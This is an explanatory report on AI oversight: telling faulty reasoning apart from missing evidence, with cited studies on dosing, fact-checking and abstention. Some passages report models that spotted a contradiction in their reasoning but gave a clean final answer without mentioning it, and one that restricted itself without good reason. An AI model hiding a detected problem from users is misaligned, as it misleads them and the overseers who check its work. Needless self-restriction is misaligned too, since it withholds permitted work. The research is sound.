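# Telling faulty reasoning apart from missing evidence in AI oversight

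## Two causes of a wrong answer, and what an overseer sees

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces before people act on it or developers use it to train the system further. The overseer is the person or AI model that checks the output and accepts, rejects or scores it. An overseer that gives a verdict on an answer is a judge, and developers often use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the judge. The usual task is to decide whether an answer is right. Working out why an answer is wrong is harder. Part of that task is telling whether the AI reasoned badly or never had the information it needed, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to correct the system.

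In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI system recommends 500 mg of a drug twice a day. The kidneys clear this drug from the body, so the dosing rule halves the dose for patients whose kidneys filter less than 30 ml a minute. This patient's kidneys filter 24 ml, so the right dose is 250 mg. The AI may have assumed healthy kidneys because nobody had entered the kidney test in the record. Or it may have had the test result but applied the rule backwards, halving the dose above 30 ml instead of below it. The doctor sees 500 mg twice a day in both cases.

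Asking the AI to show its working helps, but not always enough. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put dosing questions about patients with failing kidneys to six freely available chatbots between July and September 2025. One question concerned a 10 kg toddler on a continuous form of dialysis. In one run, Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear the antibiotic, then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day. The investigators' own reading of the literature gave 800 to 1,200 mg a day for a child of that weight. Claude also restated its dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the true figure. The restatement is plainly an arithmetic error, since all the numbers were in the answer. The cause of the low dose is harder to identify because the answer leaves out the step that produced it. Claude may have recalled a wrong dosing target or miscalculated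 from a right one.

### Evidence and inference

Evidence here means the information an answer is based on: the question, any documents that came with it, results from tools such as a search engine, and facts the model recalls from training. Missing evidence is a failure in which the model's information did not settle the question. Faulty reasoning is a failure in which the information was enough but the conclusion did not follow from it. False information counts as missing evidence because it does not settle the question either. For example, another patient's kidney test, misfiled in this patient's record, does not establish the right dose for this patient.

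*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related term, "sufficient context", for supplied text that contains enough to answer the question. Its definition is looser in one respect, because the text only needs to support a plausible answer, which may be false. The misfiled kidney test would count as sufficient context under this definition.

Incomplete evidence can also be enough to answer a question. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on this point, built from scoring systems that doctors use. The CHADS2 score, which estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives two points for an earlier stroke and one point for each of four other risk factors. A total of two or more means high risk. A patient who has already had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if nobody has measured her blood pressure. More generally,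 let L and H be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and T the threshold. The known facts are enough if L ≥ T or H < T, but not if L < T ≤ H.

Whether the evidence was sufficient and whether the conclusion followed are separate matters, so there are four combinations. For the patient whose kidneys filter 24 ml a minute, they come out like this:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
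|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficient | Test in the record, rule applied correctly: 250 mg | Test in the record, rule applied the wrong way round: 500 mg |
| Evidence insufficient | No test, AI assumes healthy kidneys and applies the rule correctly: 500 mg | No test, AI assumes healthy kidneys and applies the rule the wrong way round: 250 mg |

The dose in the bottom right-hand cell is right only by luck, because the wrong assumption and the misapplied rule cancel out. Two faults can also make the error larger. If the AI had no kidney test and also doubled the dose through an arithmetic error, it would recommend 1,000 mg, and adding the test would reduce that only to 500 mg. An AI with a single fault can also be right by luck. If it assumes healthy kidneys, it gives the right dose to every patient who has them.

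It is hard to say how often real models reach correct answers by luck. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the supplied text was not sufficient. Some of those answers were guesses at yes-or-no questions, but in many cases the model probably knew the answer from training, so the figure overstates luck. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the stated grounds for correct decisions about policies, contracts and similar rules. In its opening example, two answers rightly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline that a waiver had excused. The other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy did not cover it.

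Across six models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete justifications by this measure. The measure is strict, so even a sound argument fails if it skips a required condition. Even the best of eighteen AI evaluators ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

One could object to the bottom left-hand cell of the table. If the evidence does not settle the question, no definite answer strictly follows from it, so the AI reasoned badly just by naming a dose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a way to answer this objection in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, a study of AI models that review fragments of computer code. One of their examples is a short function that wipes a data structure and then returns a number. Whether it always returns zero depends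 on a definition outside the fragment. It does if the structure holds the numbers itself, but it may not if the structure holds only the address of numbers stored elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call each way of filling in the missing code a completion, and ask which completions it is reasonable to allow. They can then separate a wrong assumption about the missing code from a wrong inference under that assumption. The same distinction applies to the dose, because the AI wrongly assumed healthy kidneys but correctly inferred what dose healthy kidneys would call for.

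Watanabe and colleagues instead treat filling in a plausible value for an absent item as a failure of reasoning, since a careful reasoner would check whether the conclusion holds for every possible value. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, this error caused 102 of the 125 wrong answers. Their description of the lapse is fair, but the same models were close to perfect when every item was present. The absent item made the difference, so this report still labels the cause missing evidence. Whether the model should have noticed the gap is a question about abstention, which means declining to answer or answering that the information is not enough.

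### A false fact recalled from training

Now suppose the test is in the record and the AI applies the rule in the right direction, but recalls the threshold as 20 ml instead of 30. It compares 24 with 20 and recommends 500 mg. That recommendation follows from the threshold the AI recalled, but the threshold is wrong.

This report counts a recalled fact as evidence, so it classes this error as missing evidence. It does so because an overseer can check an inference by reading it, but can check the threshold only by knowing it or looking it up. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gives some support for separating facts from inferences. Its method scores each step of a medical answer twice, once for whether the facts match medical textbooks and once for how much the step raises the probability of the correct answer. A step can get a good second score even if it relies on a false claim.

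Other researchers classify these errors differently. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that match patients to clinical trials, notes that there is no single accepted scheme for classifying errors. It counts both absent knowledge and wrongly recalled knowledge as reasoning errors, and points out that a lack of knowledge often leads to incorrect reasoning. *ReasoningLens* (2026) also counts incorrect recall as a reasoning error. *HAD* (2025), which classifies false and unsupported statements by language models, treats a failure of recall as a separate type. *MMErroR* (2026), which covers models that read images, separates misused knowledge from reasoning errors but counts a missing premise as a reasoning error.

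Part of the disagreement is about what a label should record. A false threshold appears in the middle of the AI's reasoning, so a scheme that sorts errors by where they appear will call it a reasoning error, while one that sorts them by origin will not. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates how an error's origin differs from the standard used to judge an answer. In its example, a document says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the document.

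The convention counts some failures as missing evidence even though more reasoning can fix them, because a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig but cannot name the famous band that played its first gig at that club. On the paper's test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98%, but without step-by-step thinking they could not recall 25% to 33%. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly.

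### Three questions about one answer

People who discuss wrong answers often confuse three questions: whether the model lacked evidence, whether it reasoned badly, and whether the overseer lacks the evidence to check the model.

A pharmacist with the full record can see whether the kidney test is there and check how the AI used it. A pharmacist who has only the recommendation can do neither, however much pharmacology she knows. Researchers call this an information asymmetry, meaning that the AI can see material the judge cannot. A trainee with the full record instead faces a capability gap, which is a difference in skill between the judge and the AI when both see the same material. The overseer can also know more than the AI did. If the laboratory phones the test result to the pharmacist but it never reaches the record, she knows that the dose is wrong and may well blame the AI's reasoning,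 because she had the evidence needed to get the dose right.

Even researchers who control what the model sees can find the first two questions hard to separate. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche gave four chatbots the kidney function and drug list of 100 elderly patients in October 2024. Answers tended to get worse as kidney function declined. This looks like faulty reasoning, because the question included the kidney value. But the question left out body weight, the reason for each drug and whether the patient was on dialysis, which a valid adjustment may require. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as long-term personal assistants, the record of the run did not establish a specific problem in 21.3% of 2,096 failures.

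Overseers can especially easily miss gaps in the evidence. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message, and some models answered as if nothing were missing. One response definitively interpreted a blood-fat test and made a recommendation, although the model had never received the question. Nothing in such a response indicates that information was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for judges of clinical notes, because an omission leaves no text to point at.

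### Four methods of oversight

Under process supervision, the overseer grades each step of a solution, either along with the final answer or instead of it. A process reward model automates this by scoring every step. *HPFA* (2026) notes, in a review of methods for tracing failures, that such models can locate the first step that goes wrong.

A critic is a model that writes objections to another model's answer for a judge to read. It might write that 24 is below the threshold and the dose should be half. The judge then decides whether the objection is sound, which should be easier than finding the flaw without help.

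In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, one for 500 mg, say, and the other for 250 mg. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's mistakes. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

In reward modelling, developers train a model to predict how highly people, or another grader, would rate an answer. They then use this model's scores to train the AI that gives the answers. In the simplest form, each answer gets one number with no explanation.

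### Why the cause matters

The obvious remedy for missing evidence is to supply it. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that hiding a category of clinical information, such as laboratory tests or symptoms, lowered the diagnostic accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B. But retrieving more documents for the model does not correct faulty reasoning. Joren and colleagues found that models answered a fair number of questions wrongly even when the documents were sufficient. Documents also made models more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had some. When the documents were insufficient, many of the answers it gave were wrong.

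Training a model to reason better has the opposite limit. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. After the same medical training, the plain model averaged 52.8% on five medical tests and the reasoning version 38.1%. These were small models from 2025, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, did improve the accuracy of the facts that the plain model used. Training of this kind can evidently help a model use what it knows, but it cannot supply the result of a kidney test that nobody entered.

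Instructions in the prompt have the same limit. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) told small Gemma, Llama and Mistral models to be entirely factual. The instruction fixed 9% to 51% of errors about facts the models could otherwise recall, but at most 3.2% of errors about facts they could not.

A developer cannot tell from an overall score which remedy to try. In *OptionWorld*, Anthropic's Fable and Alibaba's Qwen earned similar scores, but information gaps made up 46.3% of Fable's classified failures and 24.9% of Qwen's. Qwen more often restricted itself without good reason. The "information gap" label is broad, since it includes information that the model could have pieced together but did not.

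Mistaking the cause of a wrong answer can also train the wrong behaviour. If the kidney test was missing but the overseer marks the answer down for poor reasoning, training on that mark may teach the AI to write longer calculations based on the same assumption. If the test was there but the overseer blames missing evidence, the AI may learn to ask for test results it already has. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reports a similar habit but does not trace it to training. In the study, three models could diagnose a synthetic patient, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician. Even when given the complete case, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. If a hospital logged both requests and deferrals as "abstained", its staff could not tell from the log whether to order a test or call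 a doctor.

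## Finding the cause by changing the evidence

The most direct way to find out why an AI gave a wrong answer is to run it again with all the evidence needed to settle the question, keeping the model, the question and the instructions the same. If the hospital's AI recommends 500 mg when the kidney test is missing from the record, staff can add the test and run the AI again. If it now recommends 250 mg, the missing test was probably the cause. If it still recommends 500 mg with both the test and the dosing rule in the record, faulty reasoning is the more likely cause.

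Reading the AI's explanation is often no substitute for changing the evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a case in which three AI agents had to decide whether the actor Glen Powell hosted an episode in season 51 of the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. They had ten sources listing that season's hosts, and none mentioned Powell. All three wrongly concluded that he had not hosted. Their reasoning was coherent, and an AI judge asked to name the cause of the error would have had trouble if it saw only the same ten sources, though one more article would have settled the matter.

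Researchers can run the same test on a whole set of questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of them correctly when it had to find the documents itself with a keyword search engine. Given all the documents that people had marked as evidence, it answered 93.49% correctly. Human annotators then checked the remaining 6.51% and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them, so those errors were failures of reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reached 83.25%, but 50 of its errors occurred because the documents were too long for it to take in at once.

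GPT-4.1 may have been partly responsible for missing the evidence it failed to find. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six AI agents the same search engine and the same 830 questions. On average, gpt-oss-120b found 52.0% of the documents that held the answer and GLM 5.1 found 78.7%. Since the search engine was the same, the difference came from the agents' queries. A weak searcher really did lack evidence when it wrote its answer, but this was partly because of its own earlier decisions.

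### Splitting an error rate in two

Once somebody has sorted the questions by whether the evidence was sufficient, the overall error rate splits into two parts:

P(error) = P(sufficient) × P(error | sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(error | insufficient)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(error | sufficient) is the share of wrong answers among questions with sufficient evidence. The identity always holds, because every question falls into one group or the other. Suppose two invented systems each answer 200 questions:

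| | Sufficient evidence | Wrong | Insufficient evidence | Wrong | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 120 | 18 (15%) | 80 | 48 (60%) | 66 |
| System B | 180 | 54 (30%) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 66 |

The identity gives an error rate of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.33 for System A and 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33 for System B, so an overall score would rank them equal. If the developer supplied the missing evidence, each system might then err on those questions as often as it did on the ones that already had complete evidence. In that case, System A would get 12 of its 80 wrong, and its total errors would fall from 66 to 30. System B would get 6 of its 20 wrong, and its total would fall only from 66 to 60.

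Even for System A, better evidence does not remove all 48 errors in the insufficient group. The true gain could also be smaller than calculated, since questions with hard-to-find evidence may be harder to reason about too. It is therefore worth running the test as well as counting the groups.

The split also depends on what counts as an error. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attributed 48.0% of errors by Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to evidence it never found. When they left out runs where the model gave no answer, that share fell to 24.4%.

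### Deciding whether the evidence was enough

Joren and colleagues designed their "sufficient context" label so that a rater could apply it without knowing the right answer. The text only has to support a plausible answer. For example, a text that places Ali in Paris is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

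They labelled 115 difficult cases by hand and used them to test automatic raters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93.0% of the time. Checking whether the right answer appeared in the text matched them 80.9% of the time. If a rater were wrong 7% of the time at random, it would put about six of System A's insufficient questions in the sufficient group and about eight sufficient ones in the insufficient group. The apparent error rate with sufficient evidence would then rise from 15% to about 17%. Mistakes concentrated on the hardest questions could distort that rate more.

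Joren and colleagues used this rater to compare models from 2024. The larger ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were good at answering when the context was sufficient, but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when it was not. The smaller ones, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often answered wrongly or abstained even when the context was sufficient. Better search would therefore have helped the small models less. Sorting the questions did not explain every error. Sometimes the document contradicted the reference answer, and in many other cases the researchers could not work out why the model erred.

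Very small models can fail almost completely even when given a passage that contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested which questions each model could answer unaided, then supplied such a passage. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed unaided, compared with 8.0% when an ordinary search engine chose the passages. A model with 360 million parameters answered none. A 3-billion-parameter model, asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, replied that the peninsula was a large body of water.

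These figures probably overstate the failures of reasoning. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, so a full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital counted as wrong. More lenient marking raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to about 21%. Pandey also required only that the passages contain the text of the answer, and a passage can mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. About half of the original question set came from a collection whose questions require combining several facts. Some of the failures may therefore have been due to missing evidence.

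### Following the evidence to the verdict

Most AI systems that look things up have several stages, and evidence can get lost at any of them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tracked evidence through a fact-checking system on 293 claims in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. The system searches a collection of texts for candidate passages and selects up to eight. A judge, here a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, reads the claim and the selected passages, then rules that the claim is supported or refuted, that the evidence conflicts, or that there is not enough information. Finally, programmed rules check the verdict and may replace it with "not enough information".

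Their made-up example is the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. The judge needs three passages to confirm it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A search for the claim could easily miss the third passage because it shares only the word "France" with the claim. The selection stage could also drop a passage that the search had found. In both cases the judge would be right to say that it lacked enough information. If it said so after receiving all three passages, missing evidence would not be the cause.

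To make searching easy, the first experiment used tiny collections that held only passages human annotators had identified as evidence. A single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system got 62 of the 228 wrong. The most common error was to answer "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence.

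Bad reasoning by the judge doesn't explain all 33 cases. The saved replies show that the judge itself abstained in only 15. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict and a rule overturned it, and ten of those verdicts were right. The worst rule was meant to check claims about what somebody had said. A list of reporting verbs triggered it, and it fired on a claim that a share of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

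Five more of the 18 were slips in filling in the reply. One claim was that Labor Day, the American holiday, was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge read a passage saying that the holiday does honour them and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

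Some of the judge's 15 abstentions are more clearly failures of reasoning than others. In one, the judge had two counts but did not divide one by the other to check a percentage. Others are debatable. The annotators decided that a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction refuted the claim that it is a horror film, but the judge abstained. A film can be both, so the abstention is defensible. In this study, "complete evidence" means evidence the annotators considered sufficient.

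Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against the full collections, with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the set of claims, and the breakdown of errors changed:

| Errors on claims with annotated evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
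| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but not selected | 2 | 3 |
| System failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, about nine in ten errors occurred after the evidence had arrived, while with the full collections, most occurred when some evidence was missing. The same judge and rules therefore look like the main problem in the first setting but a minor one in the second.

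The two columns are not strictly comparable, however. For the 100 real-world claims, the first column records whether the judge received the annotators' own written answers, while the second records only whether it received some passage from each web page the annotators had cited. A missing page also does not prove that the evidence was insufficient, because the system was still right on 23 of the 60 claims for which a cited page was missing from the collection.

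The table also leaves out the whole drop in accuracy on the Wikipedia claims. Almost all of that drop came from 65 claims for which "not enough information" was the right verdict. The system got 49 of them right with the small collections and 14 with the full ones. For most of the 65, the small collections had no passage on the claim's subject, so abstaining was easy. The full Wikipedia had plenty of related material, and the judge usually ruled for or against the claim even though that material did not settle it.

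Pavlíček and colleagues mostly observed where the evidence stopped. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) instead repairs one stage at a time, in AI agents that keep notes on past conversations. The researchers first replace the agent's search of its notes with a perfect search. If that fixes the answer, the search was at fault. If it doesn't, they give the agent the relevant parts of the original conversations. If the answer is then correct, this suggests that the agent never wrote the information down properly. If it is still wrong, this suggests that the agent could not use the information.

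The result of adding evidence depends on where in the agent's process it is added. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of an agent's first search results. The two agents, built on Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron, opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the agent's input worked much better, raising accuracy over unaided search by 57.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. Someone simply counting failures would classify those runs as faulty reasoning, although the model never stated a conclusion.

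### Taking evidence away

The test also works in reverse. When an AI gives the right answer, an overseer can remove evidence the answer depends on and ask again. An AI that was relying on that evidence should now say it does not have enough. If it repeats its answer, it was probably relying on something else, such as a remembered fact or a guess. Supplying missing evidence cannot reveal this, because that test starts from wrong answers.

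Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, 2022) tried this on three language models trained to check claims against text from Wikipedia. They began with claims that all three models had judged correctly, then deleted a sentence or phrase from the evidence while keeping it grammatical. Human annotators decided whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. They disagreed with the models in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, and agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases where all three treated it as insufficient.

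The models noticed 63% of the gaps left by removing part of a date, but only 21% of those left by removing an adverb. One claim, for instance, was that a producer had "heavily revised" a film script. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on patterns in the wording of claims or on facts from their training. The models became considerably better at noticing gaps after training on examples with evidence removed. The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are much older and smaller than today's chatbots, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure applies to any model.

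### Where the test can mislead

All these experiments assume that someone can say what counts as complete evidence, which depends on what the AI already knows. An AI that knows Alder is in France needs only two of the three Acme passages. Atanasova and colleagues told their annotators to ignore anything they knew about a claim, and found that this was one of the hardest parts of the job. In the hospital, adding the kidney test is enough only if the AI remembers the dosing rule correctly. If it recalls the threshold as 20 ml instead of 30, it will recommend 500 mg with or without the test, and the error will look like faulty reasoning. To rule this out, staff have to supply the rule too, even if they expect the AI to know it.

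Adding evidence also adds text, which can itself make a model's answers worse. In Pandey's experiment, when the 7-billion-parameter model received a passage containing the answer, it failed to correctly answer 41.6% of the questions it had got right unaided. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents answered none correctly in 147 attempts when given three true but irrelevant passages. It abstained every time because, in that condition, it was instructed to answer only from the documents.

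A long input alone can make a model's reasoning fail, even when no evidence is missing. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens (word fragments), Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the facts and question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from a general-knowledge exam, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. In another example, the problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 blank spaces. The model's answer correctly gave x2 as 100, but ended by stating that the value of x2 was missing and x3 could not be found. An overseer who read only the last line of that answer would conclude that evidence was missing.

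One precaution is to compare the added evidence with unhelpful text of the same length. Pagadala and colleagues did this in a larger experiment without search tools, using on-topic passages that did not contain the answer.

They also found that asking again in the same conversation can lower accuracy. With the same passages containing the answer, Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points lower if the conversation already included its own confident wrong answer, and 32.9 points lower if the user insisted that the wrong answer was right. The other three models lost at most two points in the first case. In the second, gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6 points, more often by abstaining than by repeating the error. Running the test in a fresh conversation is therefore safer. Otherwise, an error caused by missing evidence may persist after the evidence arrives because the AI has already committed to its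 answer.

An AI's answers can also change between identical runs. Pavlíček and colleagues set their judge to be as predictable as possible and ran the same claims twice. With the small collections, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed even though every request was identical. With the full collections, 32 changed, although all but one of the requests were identical. Suppose an AI gets a question wrong half the time. A single rerun with new evidence will then come out right half the time even if the evidence makes no difference. Five wrong answers without the evidence and five right ones with it would be far more convincing, since chance would produce that pattern less than once in a thousand times. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who blame an agent's failure on something earlier in its history should rerun the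 agent repeatedly from a saved point with that item changed, and compare the results with reruns in which nothing has changed.

Finally, an error can come from both missing evidence and faulty reasoning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a failure to use evidence if the agent had found at least one of the documents that held the answer. But in 43.2% of these errors for gpt-oss-120b, the agent had found only some of those documents. More searching might have fixed some of these cases, better reasoning might have fixed others, and some may have needed both.

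The same problem arises for a single answer. Suppose the hospital's AI lacks the kidney test and also doubles the dose by mistake. Adding the test result halves the dose in its answer, but the answer is still wrong. An overseer who records only "right" or "wrong" would miss that change and blame the AI's reasoning.

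## Whether models say when information is missing

Rerunning an AI with fuller evidence works only if the overseer suspects that something is missing and can find it. The overseer's job would be easier if the AI reported the gap. For example, the hospital's AI could write that the record contains no kidney test, and the doctor would order one instead of acting on the wrong dose.

### Deleting a condition

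To find out whether models do this, researchers usually take a problem with a known answer and delete something needed to solve it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, used school problems like this one:

| | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | James runs three sprints, three times a week. Each sprint is 60 metres. How far does he run in a week? | 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres |
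| After | James runs three sprints, three times a week. How far does he run in a week? | Nine times the length of a sprint, which is unknown |

The researchers' definition requires that the full set of conditions allow exactly one answer, and that the set with one condition removed not do so. The researchers deleted one number at random from each school problem. People then discarded any problems that still had a solution, which left 582.

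Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort possible responses to the shortened problem into five types. The model can silently invent a length and answer 540 metres. It can state an assumption, such as 100 metres a sprint, and answer 900. It can also decline to answer, give a formula such as 9d, or ask how long a sprint is. Tong and colleagues treat a stated assumption as a failure, though a milder one than silent invention. The difference is large for an overseer, because she can check a stated assumption.

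### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On the shortened school problems, the reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as many tokens as on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, but objected to only 16.5% of the shortened problems. GPT-4o, a chat model, wrote about 200 tokens on both versions and objected to 46.9%. One reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, did better than GPT-4o, objecting to 55.7%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

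The models had usually suspected the gap almost at once, so the extra text was not spent finding it. DeepSeek-R1 voiced some doubt about the question in 95.5% of cases, on average in the second of about 54 paragraphs, but then kept looking for an answer. In one problem, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the model had to find the original price. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and offered to finish the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 also noted that the discount was missing, but began to consider whether 25% was standard.

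Perhaps the models simply took each question as an instruction to produce a number. In that case, telling them to check the question first should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested this on 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. They inserted errors instead of deleting conditions. In one example, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but another sentence puts the German share at 20%. The percentages below show how often each model pointed out the flaw, with and without an instruction to look for one:

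| Model | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

The models could evidently find many flaws that they did not mention unprompted. In one case, a question given to DeepSeek-R1 said that Mariah had used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, and also that she had used 182 yards. The model went over the contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning and settled on 182. Its final answer did not mention the problem, so a user who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt the question.

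The table only partly measures how models handle bad evidence, because two of the four types of flaw were mistakes in a partly worked solution, which are closer to faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues also gave the instruction only with flawed problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the instruction would make a model object to a sound problem.

### From detection to abstention

A model that answers a question with a missing condition may not have noticed the gap, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two separately. Their detection rate is the share of such questions on which the model's reasoning explicitly recognises that something is missing or ambiguous. Their overall abstention rate is the share on which the final answer declines.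 The two are related as follows:

P(abstains) = P(detects) × P(abstains | detects)

This holds only if a model has detected the gap whenever it abstains. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that the model had detected the gap each time.

Gu and colleagues tested two reasoning models on questions in mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis:

| Model and method | Detects | Abstains | Abstains after detecting |
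|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unmodified | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| With an instruction to check | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unmodified | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| With an instruction to check | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

Detection was much lower here than in Fan and colleagues' study. The questions were more varied, and Fan and colleagues counted any paragraph that expressed doubt, a looser standard than explicit recognition.

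Gu and colleagues propose a training method called Judge-Then-Solve. Before the model starts on a solution, it must write a short judgement of whether the question contains enough information. If the judgement is "unanswerable", the model must stop and decline to answer. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for, among other things, acting in line with its judgement.

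The training almost eliminated cases where the model detected a gap and answered anyway. It helped less with detection. Qwen3 detected no more gaps after training than with a simple instruction, and it still answered more than a quarter of the questions with missing information. The trained models also declined some complete questions (7.6% for DeepSeek and 5.3% for Qwen3), while the unmodified models answered all of them. The share of correct answers fell by about four to five percentage points.

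### Why models carry on

One likely reason models don't say when information is missing is that they are trained on problems that always have an answer. Tong and colleagues trained models only on solvable problems, then tested them on problems with missing premises. Responses that asked for the missing premise scored highest, and those that invented one without saying so scored lowest. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 29.2 to 5.3. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7. But training a Llama model only on solvable problems raised its score slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2.

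The habit can also pass from one model to another. Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The Qwen model's answers became longer, and it abstained less often on the school problems.

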